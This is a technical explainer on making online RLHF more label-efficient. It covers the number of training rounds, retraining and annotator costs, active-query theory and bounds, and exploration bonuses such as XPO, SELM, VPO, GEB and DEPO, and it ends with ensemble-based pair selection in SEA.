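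*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses three rounds, a common choice, but this may be too few. In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, each round's policies had a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than the previous round's, with no sign of a limit by the third.

Theory doesn't yet give a useful number of rounds. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) poses the general question of whether a learner can do as well with a few batches as with a new policy after every observation. Xiong and colleagues prove that their method needs a number of rounds proportional to $d$, the number of features in the reward model, up to a logarithmic factor. Greater precision requires larger batches but hardly any more rounds. With 1,000 features, however, the guarantee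 requires thousands of rounds, so it can't explain why two or three work so well in practice.

### What each refresh costs

Retraining from the beginning becomes expensive as the number of rounds grows. If the rounds are equal in size and each one trains on all the labels so far, the total number of labels processed is

$$\frac{N}{F}\,(1 + 2 + \dots + F) = \frac{N(F+1)}{2}.$$

If $N$ labels are split equally across rounds, retraining on all the labels collected so far in each round means processing $2N$ labels over three rounds and $15.5N$ over thirty. Continuing from the latest policy and training only on the new labels means processing $N$, regardless of the number of rounds. With three rounds, this halves the number of labels processed, which matches the result of Dong and colleagues, who halved training time and saw no loss in quality.

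*Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) analyses a method that trains the reward model on each label only once. The method's computing time grows linearly with the number of rounds $T$, whereas the time needed to refit on all past labels grows as $T^2 \log T$.

Some developers still prefer to restart each round of training from the same checkpoint. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which trains a model to operate computers, does this for supervised training and collects new demonstrations after each run. Improvements then reach the new model through the data, while any harmful changes from earlier runs are discarded. The demonstrations aren't preference labels, but the same reasoning applies to RLHF.

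Whether the cost of retraining matters depends on the price of a label. At the earlier estimate of $30 for one pass through 92,000 comparisons, thirty rounds of refitting an eight-billion-parameter reward model on a total of 100,000 labels would cost about $500. That is 1% of the price of the labels at 50 cents each. With Luna, the labels would cost only about $23, so refitting would be more than twenty times as expensive as the labels. (Policy training would cost extra in both cases.)

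Collecting new feedback from the current model also requires the developer to generate at least two responses per label, whereas a public dataset comes with responses already generated. For a fixed number of labels, generation costs about the same whether the developer collects them in two rounds or two hundred.

When people provide the feedback, paying them to wait can cost more than the computing. Suppose twenty annotators earn $18 an hour for an eight-hour day and have nothing to label for two days while the developer retrains the policy and generates new responses. If they are paid for that time, each round wastes $5,760 in wages. Ten rounds waste $57,600, more than the price of 100,000 labels at 50 cents each. The GPUs sit idle while the annotators work, and eight of them at $3 an hour cost about $4,000 a week, unless another project can use them.

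The developer can avoid most of this by having the annotators start on responses from the previous policy while the new one trains. If a batch takes seven days to label and retraining takes two, a six-week contract has room for four batches when labeling and training alternate and six when they overlap. The drawback is that the responses come from a policy that is one round out of date.

Tang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that this is acceptable. When they shuffled the pairs from an online run slightly, so that the policy saw some of them a little early or late, performance stayed the same. It fell sharply only with more shuffling. Their runs had 4,000 updates on batches of 32 pairs, so it's unclear whether a week's delay is comparable to the slight shuffling. A developer could check by measuring the KL divergence between the policy that generated a batch and the policy about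 to train on it.

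## How many comparisons learning requires in theory

Experiments with a few schedules and dataset sizes can't reveal how few labels would have been enough. To find out, theorists simplify online RLHF until they can prove how many comparisons an algorithm needs. They usually work with the contextual dueling bandit mentioned earlier, in which each round $t$ goes as follows:

1. A prompt $x_t$ arrives at random.
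2. The learner chooses two responses, $y_t^1$ and $y_t^2$.
3. If the learner asks, the oracle prefers $y_t^1$ with the Bradley–Terry probability $\sigma\big(r(x_t,y_t^1) - r(x_t,y_t^2)\big)$.

Most proofs also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $r(x,y) = \phi(x,y)^\top\theta^*$. The features $\phi$ might be a response's length, politeness and number of factual errors. The learner can measure these but must estimate the weights $\theta^*$ from labels.

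Regret adds up how much reward the learner gives up by not choosing the best response:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[\max_y r(x_t,y) - r(x_t,y_t^1)\Big].$$

Query complexity is the number of rounds in which the learner asks for a label. If a service answers a million prompts and gets labels for 400 of them, the number of rounds $T$ is a million and the query complexity is 400. Sample complexity is the number of comparisons needed to find a policy whose average reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. When the learner asks for a label in every round, the two are the same.

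Regret matters most when the responses go to real users. In ordinary RLHF, nobody relies on the responses generated during training, so the developer cares mainly about the final policy and the number of labels.

### Asking only when the answer is uncertain

A learner can act in every round and still pay for very few labels. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, prove this for an algorithm called APPO. It measures uncertainty with the formula given earlier, $\sqrt{z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z}$, where $z$ is the difference between the features of two responses and $\Sigma$ summarises the pairs labelled so far. In each round, APPO does the following:

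1. Estimate the weights from the labels collected so far.
2. Draw $y^2$ uniformly at random from all possible responses.
3. For every response, estimate its lead over $y^2$ and add a bonus of $c$ times the uncertainty. Choose the response with the highest total as $y^1$.
4. If the uncertainty about this pair is at most a threshold $\Gamma$, use the pair without asking for a label and leave the policy unchanged.
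5. Otherwise, draw $y^1$ again from the current policy, ask the oracle, and update the policy.

The number of labels is limited because each one reduces the uncertainty about similar pairs. The squared uncertainties of all the labelled pairs sum to at most about $d$, up to a logarithmic factor. Each pair labelled under step 4's test adds more than $\Gamma^2$ to this sum, so there can be only about $d/\Gamma^2$ of them.

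The unlabelled rounds cost nothing if $\Gamma$ is small enough. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest difference in reward between the best response to a prompt and any response that isn't the best. When APPO doesn't ask, its choice is within $2c\Gamma$ of the best reward. If $2c\Gamma$ is less than $\Delta$, the only response that close is a best one, so the regret for that round is exactly zero. Since $c$ grows with $\sqrt{d}$, the threshold has to be about $\Delta/\sqrt{d}$, which leads to

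$$\text{Regret} = \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \text{Queries} = \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\Delta^2}\right).$$

The notation $\tilde{O}$ leaves out constants and logarithms. Neither bound grows with the number of rounds. With 10 features and a gap of 0.5, the formulas give 400 labels and a regret of 200. If the algorithm asked for a label in every round, its regret would be of order $d\sqrt{T}$. After a million rounds, that would be a regret of 10,000 and a million labels.

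The number of labels rises quickly on harder problems. With 100 features and a gap of 0.1, the formula gives a million labels. The last layer of Llama 3 8B has 4,096 features, which at the same gap would take 1.7 billion labels, or about $840 million at 50 cents each. The formula also omits the proof's constants, which are enormous. With them included, the bound for 10 features, a gap of 0.5 and rewards that differ by at most one point is about 900 billion labels at 95% confidence. The bounds therefore show what makes a problem harder, but a developer can't use them to set a budget.

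The gap is a particular problem for language models. Replacing one word in the best answer with a synonym might change its reward by 0.001, and a gap that small multiplies the bound by a million. The developer must also know $\Delta$ before training to set the threshold. Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values, but each trial could use up labels. They acknowledge that their proof doesn't apply directly to ADPO, the version they built for language models.

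*Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) uses a test that is easier to approximate with a neural network. The algorithm draws random reward models that all fit the existing labels reasonably well, and requests a label only if the models disagree enough about the two responses. Wu and Sun prove that its trade-off between regret and queries is close to the best possible in a setting where each action can affect later ones.

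### Which prompts to label

APPO has to take whichever prompt arrives, but a developer with a collection of prompts can choose which ones to label. Most developers choose uniformly at random. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, prove that uniform sampling can leave the policy badly wrong on some prompts when there are far more prompts than labels.

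Their example has $N$ prompts, each with one good and one bad response, and each response has two features. The good response's features minus the bad one's are $(1, 0)$ on all but one prompt and $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ on the remaining prompt. The true reward weights are $\alpha(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, so the good response's reward is higher by $\alpha/2$ on every prompt.

With 100,000 prompts, 1,000 labels and $\alpha/2$ set to 11.5, as in the proof for that many prompts, there is a 98% chance that random sampling misses the odd prompt and that every label favours the good response. The best-fitting weights are then $(\alpha, 0)$, with all the weight on the first feature. These weights rank the responses correctly on 99,999 prompts but wrongly on the odd one, where picking the bad response loses 11.5 points of reward.

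Das and colleagues propose an algorithm, APO, that finds the most uncertain pair of responses for each prompt and then requests a label for the most uncertain of these pairs. In the example, labeling one ordinary prompt lowers the uncertainty about all the other ordinary prompts, so APO would reach the odd prompt by its second label. In general, they prove that APO's gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ for $T$ labels, so halving the gap takes four times as many labels.

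The result depends heavily on how one measures the gap. Das and colleagues use the loss on the worst prompt, which suits a developer worried about a rare but dangerous request. The loss in the example averages only about 0.0001 points over all 100,000 prompts, so uniform sampling looks fine by that measure.

Their experiments suggest that choosing pairs can help on average too. In a task where GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, wrote positive film reviews, a reward model trained on a selected 5% of 5,000 labelled pairs was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. In a second test on Anthropic's dialogue data, the policy trained with APO won 60% of comparisons against one trained on randomly chosen pairs. The researchers had filled more than half of that training pool with pairs whose rewards were close, so that careful selection would matter.

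### Some pairs need many more labels than others

These bounds assume the worst case, so they are the same whether most of the comparisons are easy or hard. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, study a learner that has a fixed pool of pairs and must identify the better response in every pair with high probability. They give what they describe as the first bound for this problem that depends on how hard the pairs actually are.

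Suppose the estimated difference in reward between two responses is 3, give or take 2, for one pair and 0.2, give or take 0.5, for another. An algorithm that tries to reduce the largest uncertainty would request a label for the first pair, even though its whole range is above zero and the better response is already clear. Zhao and Jun's method would instead request a label for the second pair, whose range includes zero.

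They turn this into a rule for dividing up the labels. If $\lambda_z$ is the share of labels that goes to the pair with feature difference $z$, the number of labels needed is roughly proportional to

$$\max_z \frac{z^\top A_\lambda^{-1} z}{(z^\top\theta^*)^2}, \qquad A_\lambda = \sum_{z} \lambda_z\,\sigma'(z^\top\theta^*)\,zz^\top.$$

The numerator is the uncertainty about a pair, and the denominator is the square of its true difference in reward. The ideal shares minimize the maximum. The algorithm doesn't know $\theta^*$, so it has to estimate these shares as labels arrive. Standard methods of experimental design leave out the denominator, so they treat easy and hard pairs alike.

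Suppose there are 100 pairs that share no features, so labeling one pair doesn't help with the others. The rewards differ by one point in 99 pairs and by 0.1 in the last. Dividing the labels equally gives a value of about 40,000, while the ideal division puts 44% of the labels on the close pair and gives about 900. If the constants and logarithms are the same in both cases, the ideal division needs about 98% fewer labels.

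Zhao and Jun also derive a lower limit for any method, and the main term of their bound matches this limit up to a factor that depends on the range of rewards. In tests on real preference datasets, their algorithms learned more accurate reward models than existing methods did.

However, a developer may not need to get every comparison right. If two responses differ by 0.01 points, finding out which is better takes about 100 times as many labels as for a difference of 0.1, and the policy gains at most 0.01 points from knowing. Zhao and Jun defend this goal by arguing that a reward model should rank all the responses, not only the best. But a developer with a limited budget should probably stop once a pair is known to be close. The proof requires every pair to have a definite winner, so it gives no guarantee for exact ties.

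### Choosing the pairs before asking anyone

All the algorithms so far need the answers to earlier questions before they can choose the next one. That is awkward with human labellers, who may take a week to return a batch. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, in *How to Query Human Feedback Efficiently in RL?*, avoid the delay by choosing all the pairs before asking for any labels:

1. Generate pairs whose features differ in as many directions as possible, without using any information about rewards.
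2. Send all the pairs to people at once.
3. Fit the reward weights to their answers.
4. Train a policy on the resulting reward model.

This works because the uncertainty formula uses the features of the labelled pairs but not the labels. The algorithm can therefore choose every pair before anyone labels them, by adding each one to $\Sigma$ and picking the next where the uncertainty would still be high. People are needed only in step 2, and they can label in parallel. The developer can also reuse the pairs for other rewards by collecting new labels for each, for example by asking one group which response is more helpful and another which is safer.

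The disadvantage is that the algorithm can't concentrate on good responses, because it hasn't identified them. It uses labels to learn about every direction, including those in which only bad responses differ. Wu and Sun add that such methods must search for the two policies whose features differ most, and that nobody knows how to do this efficiently even for quite simple problems.

Zhan and colleagues consider robots as well as language models, and they call a whole sequence of actions a trajectory. Comparing trajectories can be wasteful when their total rewards are far apart, so they also analyse comparisons between single actions. The number of labels needed then depends on how much one action can change the eventual reward.

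### When one response is far better

A large difference in reward makes a pair easy to judge but the label less informative. If the better response wins with probability $p$, the label has variance $p(1-p)$. This variance is also the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve, and it measures how much a label reveals about the difference in reward. For a large difference $R$, the variance is about $e^{-R}$.

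| Difference in reward | Chance that the better response wins | $p(1-p)$ | Labels needed to estimate the difference to within about half a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 88,000 |

When the reward difference between two responses grows from 10 points to 11, the better response's chance of winning rises from 99.995% to 99.998%. A developer would need tens of thousands of labels to notice the change, because the better response wins almost every comparison in both cases.

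This is why most bounds grow exponentially with the range of rewards. They contain a factor $\kappa = 1/[p(1-p)]$, calculated for the most lopsided pair possible. The number of labels grows with $\kappa$ for APO and with $\kappa^2$ for APPO and the method of Zhan and colleagues. For a range of 10 points, $\kappa$ is about 22,000 and $\kappa^2$ is about 485 million. Ranges this wide can arise when a question has one correct answer and the oracle almost never prefers a wrong one.

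Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that the problem lies partly in how algorithms choose which responses to compare. Some compare a response from the current policy with one from the starting policy, as Xiong and colleagues did in their version of iterative DPO. Once the policy has improved, its response nearly always wins, even if it is far from the best possible, so the label provides little information about how to improve further.

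They tested this with three rounds of iterative DPO. When both responses came from the latest policy, it beat the starting policy on 91.2% of prompts after the third round, compared with 89.4% when one response came from the starting policy. The average reward differed by 2.6 points. (The paper's table appears to swap the two rewards for that round, since its text and main results both favour drawing the two responses from the latest policy.)

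Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that some existing algorithms really can get stuck for an exponentially long time. One of their examples has three possible responses:

- The starting policy almost always writes a response with reward 0.
- Another response has the maximum reward, $R$.
- The third has a reward of $R - 2$.

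The learner compares its own response with the starting policy's, as XPO and similar methods do. Both good responses nearly always win this comparison, so the learner can't tell which is better. If the maximum reward is 10 and the starting policy writes each good response once in 10,000 attempts, the learner can stay at a disadvantage for 10,000 rounds. The theorem guarantees only that the learner has at least a 1 in 64 chance of losing 0.01 points.

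Drawing both responses from the current policy can fail too. In another example, an algorithm that gives extra credit to uncertain responses keeps comparing two poor ones with each other, because its estimates of how each compares with a third are uncertain. The third is the best, but the policy almost never generates it. With a reward range of 1 and a KL coefficient of 0.02, the algorithm has at least a 16% chance of staying half a point below the best policy for more than $10^{21}$ rounds.

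### Comparing against a slowly improving opponent

The algorithm that Chen and colleagues propose, SE-POPO, keeps the two responses closer in quality by updating the policy that writes the second one:

1. Use the starting policy as the opponent.
2. Train a new policy for many rounds, each time comparing one of its responses with one of the opponent's.
3. Make the trained policy the new opponent.
4. Return to step 2, starting the training again from the original policy.

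In step 2, the algorithm adds a bonus for responses that might have a high chance of beating the opponent. Earlier methods gave the bonus to responses that might have a high reward, but when the opponent is weak, the reward is much harder to estimate than the chance of winning.

The proof relies on a fact about the Bradley–Terry model. Let $y^*$ be the best response, $y$ the learner's and $y'$ the opponent's. If $y$ is at most one point better than $y'$, then

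$$r(y^*) - r(y) \;\le\; 20R\,\big[P(y^* \succ y') - P(y \succ y')\big].$$

So if the learner beats the opponent almost as often as the best response would, its reward must also be close to the best. The factor is $20R$ instead of something exponential. When the opponent is much too weak for this, the learner can still beat it clearly, which makes the next opponent better by at least a fixed amount. After about $R$ changes of opponent, the gap is small enough for the inequality to apply. Chen and colleagues show that the whole process needs

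$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{d\,R^7 \log|\mathcal{R}|}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

labels, where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions the learner considers.

This settles a question that earlier researchers had left open, but $R^7$ is also large. If we ignore constants and other factors, it is bigger than $e^{2R}$ for ranges between roughly 2 and 6.6 points. It doesn't fall below $e^R$ until about 21.5 points, where the oracle would choose the worse response about once in two billion comparisons. The guarantee is therefore a real improvement only for extremely lopsided preferences, although the algorithm may do much better than its bound.

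Chen and colleagues ran a simplified version of SE-POPO for three rounds on an eight-billion-parameter model. It scored 40.1% on AlpacaEval 2, after correction for length, against 36.1% for iterative DPO. The scores were closer, 73.3% against 72.4%, when the reward model used in training judged responses to new prompts. SE-POPO's answers were about 4% longer on AlpacaEval. SE-POPO therefore produced a somewhat better policy after the same number of rounds, but the experiment didn't measure how many labels it would save in reaching a given quality.

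In each round, Li and Yan compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. Wu and Sun had recommended this in 2023 for almost the opposite reason. They worried that two responses from the same policy would become too similar to be worth comparing.

With a KL coefficient of $\beta$, the regret of Li and Yan's method grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, with no exponential factor in the bound. When $\beta$ is close to zero, this is about $\sqrt{T}$, the same rate as earlier methods. At $\beta = 1$ it is $T^{2/3}$, which means slower learning, and Li and Yan conjecture that some slowdown is necessary to avoid the exponential factor. Their analysis has no prompts, and the regret grows with the square of the number of possible responses. With only 1,000 responses, the bound would guarantee nothing useful until about $10^{12}$ rounds, and a language model has vastly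 more possible responses than that.

### Where language models break the assumptions

Real RLHF needs far fewer labels than these bounds suggest. Dong and colleagues improved an eight-billion-parameter model with 60,000 labelled pairs, while $d^2$ alone is nearly 17 million for a model with 4,096 features. Probably only a few directions matter much in practice, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

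**Linear rewards.** Das and colleagues suggest using the output of a language model's last hidden layer as the features. The reward is then linear as long as the rest of the network stays fixed. Ordinary training changes all the layers, so the features of an old pair change too, and $\Sigma$ no longer describes what the model has learned from that pair. The true reward may also depend on something the features don't capture. In that case the algorithm's uncertainty can become small even when its answer is wrong, because it covers only the weights. SE-POPO's main theorem assumes instead that the probability of winning, rather than the reward, is linear in known features, though Chen and colleagues extend the result to some more general models.

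The proofs assume that the learner can find the best-fitting reward function and the best policy for it in every round. APPO also searches all possible responses for the one with the highest optimistic estimate. It draws the other response uniformly from everything the model could write, so that response would almost always be gibberish. In practice, developers take a limited number of gradient steps and sample a few responses per prompt. Chen and colleagues had to drop part of their objective because generating new responses during each update was too slow. They prove that the shortened objective has nearly the same guarantee when the KL coefficient is small, but the proof still assumes exact optimisation.

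The theory assumes an unbiased oracle, whose labels are sampled from the Bradley–Terry model, but real oracles don't label this way. A labeller who clicks the wrong button 2% of the time never chooses either response more than 98% of the time, so a reward difference of 10 points looks like one of 3.9. A deterministic reward model makes differences look too large instead. It always chooses the same response from a pair, which under Bradley–Terry implies an infinite difference in reward, even if the model's two scores are almost equal.

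Bias does more damage, because the uncertainty formula gives a lower value as labels accumulate, even when the labels are wrong. Once a method like APPO has collected enough labels on pairs that differ in length, it stops selecting pairs to learn about length, and any bias the judge has towards longer answers stays in the method's estimate.

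## Choosing which two responses to compare

The algorithms in these proofs choose their pairs deliberately, whereas ordinary online DPO samples two responses from the current policy and sends them to the oracle, no matter how similar they are. Researchers call this passive exploration because the responses differ only through the randomness of sampling.

In an example from Asghari and colleagues' DeepMind study, a prompt asks whether a remark about the water in lettuce and cucumbers expresses a positive or a negative sentiment. Two of the policy's 16 responses were "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." Both give the same answer, so the policy learns almost nothing about sentiment whichever one the oracle picks. Two others were "positive" and "Neutral", and a label on that pair shows which answer the oracle prefers.

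The waste grows as the policy becomes more consistent. Suppose it gives one answer 90% of the time and a second answer the other 10%. Two random samples then differ in 18% of cases, so at $2 a label, each comparison between different answers costs about $11. If the policy gives the first answer 99% of the time, that cost rises to about $101.

Passive exploration can also miss the best response. Xie, Foster and colleagues prove this in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) with an example that has only two possible responses. If the starting policy almost never writes the better one, online DPO has a fixed chance of staying at least an eighth of a point below the best policy for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, where $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. That is about 260 rounds at $\beta = 0.02$ and about 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. Li and Yan note that InstructGPT worked best with values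 of $\beta$ of about this size.

One way to get more informative pairs is to change the training objective so that the policy writes less familiar responses. Another is to have the policy write many responses and use an ensemble of reward models to pick the pair whose outcome is most uncertain.

### Adding optimism to DPO

The first approach uses optimism in the face of uncertainty, an old principle in learning theory. The learner acts as if untested options are as good as the evidence allows. By trying them, it either gains reward or learns that they are worse than it assumed.

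XPO, the algorithm of Xie and colleagues, does this by adding one term to the DPO loss. To see where the term comes from, recall that DPO writes a reward in terms of its best policy $\pi$, as $\beta \log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)] + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last part, $\beta \log Z(x)$, is also the highest value that any policy can reach under this reward, after the KL penalty. An optimistic learner should therefore favour reward functions that fit the labels and make $\beta \log Z(x)$ large. However, adding ten points to every response would raise it by ten without changing a single preference. The fix is to measure it against the average reward of the reference policy's own responses:

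$$\beta \log Z(x) - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,y)\big] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

The constant doesn't depend on $\pi$. Being optimistic thus comes down to lowering the probability of responses that the reference policy would write. If $\tilde y_i$ is a response sampled from the reference policy for prompt $x_i$, the XPO loss is

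$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{XPO}} = \sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(i) + \alpha \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(\tilde y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $\alpha$ controls how strongly the policy explores.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference policy writes them 50%, 45% and 5% of the time. The oracle has compared only A and B. Here are two policies that DPO can't tell apart:

| | A | B | C | DPO loss | Average of $\log \pi$ over the reference policy's responses |
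|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 60% | 30% | 10% | Same | −0.91 |
| Second policy | 30% | 15% | 55% | Same | −1.49 |

The DPO loss depends only on how much more likely A is than B. Both policies make A twice as likely as B, so the loss is the same for both. The extra term favours the second policy, which will write C more than half the time in the next round. The oracle then judges C, and if C is poor, training on the new labels brings its probability back down.

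The term discourages familiar responses but doesn't indicate which unfamiliar ones are worth trying. This hardly matters with three responses, but a language model has a vast number of unfamiliar responses, most of them bad, so the term has to stay small.

XPO also changes which two responses the oracle compares. It samples one from the current policy and one from the reference policy, because Xie and colleagues show that sampling both from the current policy can stop the algorithm from exploring. With this pairing, the number of labels in their guarantee no longer grows exponentially as $\beta$ shrinks.

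Xie and colleagues tested XPO by training an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds. The model scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Iterative DPO with the same number of labels scored 27.3% and 24.9%. They warn that repeating a run with a different random seed can move these scores by three or four points, so either gap could be chance.

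### SELM, VPO and COPO

Two other groups published almost the same bonus in May 2024. *Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents SELM, whose bonus has the same form as XPO's. But SELM replaces the reference policy with the newly trained one after every round, so the policy moves away from what it wrote most recently instead of from what the starting model wrote.

For each prompt in the UltraFeedback dataset, SELM generates one new response from the policy. A small ranking model ranks it against the two responses already in the dataset, and SELM trains on the best and worst of the three. If the new response ranks second, SELM drops it and trains on the two from the dataset. SELM raised the AlpacaEval 2 scores of two models by 16.2 and 11.8 points, but these gains are measured against the models before any of this training, so they include any improvement that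 ordinary iterative DPO would have produced.

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* presents the third method, VPO. It starts from the reward function and adds the same kind of bonus for a high best achievable value, measured against a fixed comparison distribution that the developer chooses. VPO can also run offline, where it reverses the sign of the bonus because it makes sense to assume that an unfamiliar response is bad when there is no chance to test it. Online, VPO samples both responses from the current policy, so it can get stuck comparing two poor responses, as in the example from Li and Yan.

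COPO, from *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025), gives a larger bonus to responses that the learner has seen less often. In a simple problem, the learner could count visits directly. The usual bonus after $n$ visits is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a response seen four times gets five times the bonus of one seen a hundred times. A language model rarely writes the same long response twice, so COPO trains a small extra module to estimate a "pseudo-count" instead. XPO's bonus, by comparison, doesn't depend on how many labels the learner already has on a particular kind of response. COPO explores only within its fixed set of prompts, and the developer still has to set the strength of the bonus by hand.

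### When an optimism bonus isn't optimistic

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that the theory behind these bonuses doesn't produce optimism. They define an optimistic bonus as one that raises a response's probability more the less often the learner has sampled that response. They prove that a bonus equal to the highest value any policy can reach, $\beta \log Z(x)$, has no effect under the usual KL penalty because of the loophole described above. Adding a constant to every response's reward obtains the whole bonus without changing the policy.

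With other penalties the bonus can do harm. If the developer uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction, for example, it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

which is largest when the policy is identical to the reference policy. The learner then gets a bonus for staying where it started.

The objection applies less to the published algorithms than it first appears. From the start, SELM's derivation subtracts the reward of the reference policy's responses, which closes the loophole, and VPO's comparison distribution also closes it. Li and colleagues conclude that the bonuses XPO, SELM and VPO use in practice meet their definition of optimism. They treat the difference as an adaptation that departs from the theory and doesn't extend beyond the ordinary KL penalty.

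Their remedy, the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), works with a whole family of penalties. If $f$ is the function that defines the penalty, the bonus is

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[u f'(u) - f(u)\big],$$

where $u$ can be any function that falls as $\pi(y\mid x)$ rises, as long as it stays above a certain minimum. XPO's bonus is the case $u = 1 - \log \pi(y\mid x)$ with the ordinary KL penalty. Another choice gives a bonus of $-\pi(y\mid x)$, which penalises the probability itself instead of its logarithm. In practice, Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to the responses that lost their comparisons, so that it never lowers the probability of a winner.

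They compared the methods over three rounds with the ordinary KL penalty, using a reward model as the oracle. The table shows win rates against the original model on new prompts.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| The bonus that the theorem rules out | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| GEB, three versions | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

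As the theorem predicts, the faulty bonus made no consistent difference. SELM beat plain DPO on one model and lost on the other, and XPO did the reverse. GEB beat DPO on both by one to three points. But it hardly changed the variety of the wording, with the share of distinct four-word sequences in the sampled responses rising from 84.2% to at most 84.5%.

Exploration should matter most when the policy rarely writes a good answer. Li and colleagues tested this in a second experiment. They took 17,000 maths problems and removed those that the starting model solved within two attempts, leaving about 12,000. Answer-checking software supplied the labels. Given 16 attempts per problem, the DPO policy solved 57.8% of an Olympiad-level test set and 23.2% of the problems from AIME 2025, a competition for American high-school students. The three versions of GEB solved 65–66% of the Olympiad-level set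 and 28–29% of the AIME problems. These gains are much larger than those on ordinary chat prompts.

They also found that performance held steady when the bonus was between a millionth and a hundredth the size of the main loss. A larger bonus interfered with learning from the labels.

DEPO, a more recent method introduced in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), gives a larger bonus to pairs of responses that differ in ways the oracle has rarely judged so far. To compute the bonus, it compresses the language model's internal representation of each response to 512 numbers and applies the uncertainty formula from the theory.

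They also report error margins of about 0.6 points on AlpacaEval 2, where after three rounds DPO scored 36.1%, XPO 38.2%, the bonus that Chen and colleagues use in SE-POPO 40.1%, and DEPO 41.6%. On prompts like those in training, the win rates were much closer together, at 72.5%, 72.9%, 73.2% and 74.1% in the same order, with similar margins. The bonuses broadened the comparisons. On a scale where 1 means that the pairs differ equally in every direction, DPO's pairs scored 0.73, XPO's 0.75 and DEPO's 0.81.

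One of their tests is also relevant to how XPO chooses pairs. DEPO's average reward after three rounds was 2.8 points higher when both responses came from the current policy than when one came from the previous round's policy and the other from the starting model. Chen and colleagues had found the same pattern with iterative DPO.

All these experiments compare policies trained on the same number of labels. A one- or two-point lead shows that a bonus can help, but not how many labels it saves.

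### Measuring uncertainty with an ensemble

A single reward model predicts about 50% both when two responses are close in quality and when they are unlike anything in its training data, so its prediction can't distinguish the two cases. More labels would reduce only the second kind of uncertainty, which is called epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble separates the two by using several reward models, or more often several small output networks, called heads, on top of one shared model. The heads start from different random values and learn from the same labels, so their predictions tend to be similar for familiar kinds of response and to differ for unfamiliar ones.

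Suppose four heads score three responses to a prompt as follows:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Response B | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Response C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |

The average scores are identical, so they give no reason to choose one pair over another. To find the most informative pair, convert each head's scores into a predicted preference with the Bradley–Terry formula and calculate the variance across the heads:

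| Pair | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 38% | 50% | 62% | 50% | 0.0075 |
| B preferred to C | 18% | 73% | 82% | 27% | 0.077 |
| A preferred to C | 12% | 73% | 88% | 27% | 0.099 |

For the last row, the average is 50% and the four predictions differ from it by −0.38, 0.23, 0.38 and −0.23. The mean square of these differences is 0.099, about 13 times the figure for A and B. All four heads score A and B nearly equally, so a label on that pair would change them little, and the algorithm should query the oracle on A and C instead. If the oracle prefers A, heads 1 and 4 have the larger losses and change the most, and the four predictions will be closer together on the next similar pair.

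### SEA

In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu and colleagues present SEA, an algorithm that combines an ensemble with Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. In Thompson sampling, the learner draws one plausible hypothesis at random and takes the action that would be best if it were true. The draws vary while the learner is uncertain, so it tries many actions, but they become more alike as evidence accumulates, and the learner settles on the best action.

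In SEA, each of 20 heads is one plausible view. The heads sit on a fixed network, and a penalty keeps each head near its own random starting point so that they don't all become the same. For each prompt, SEA does the following:

1. Sample 20 responses from the current policy.
2. Pick a head at random, and take the response that it scores highest.
3. Take as the second response the one whose comparison with the first has the largest variance across the heads.
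4. Send the pair to the oracle, then update the heads and the policy.

In the example above, if step 2 picks head 3, the first response is A, and step 3 then selects C.

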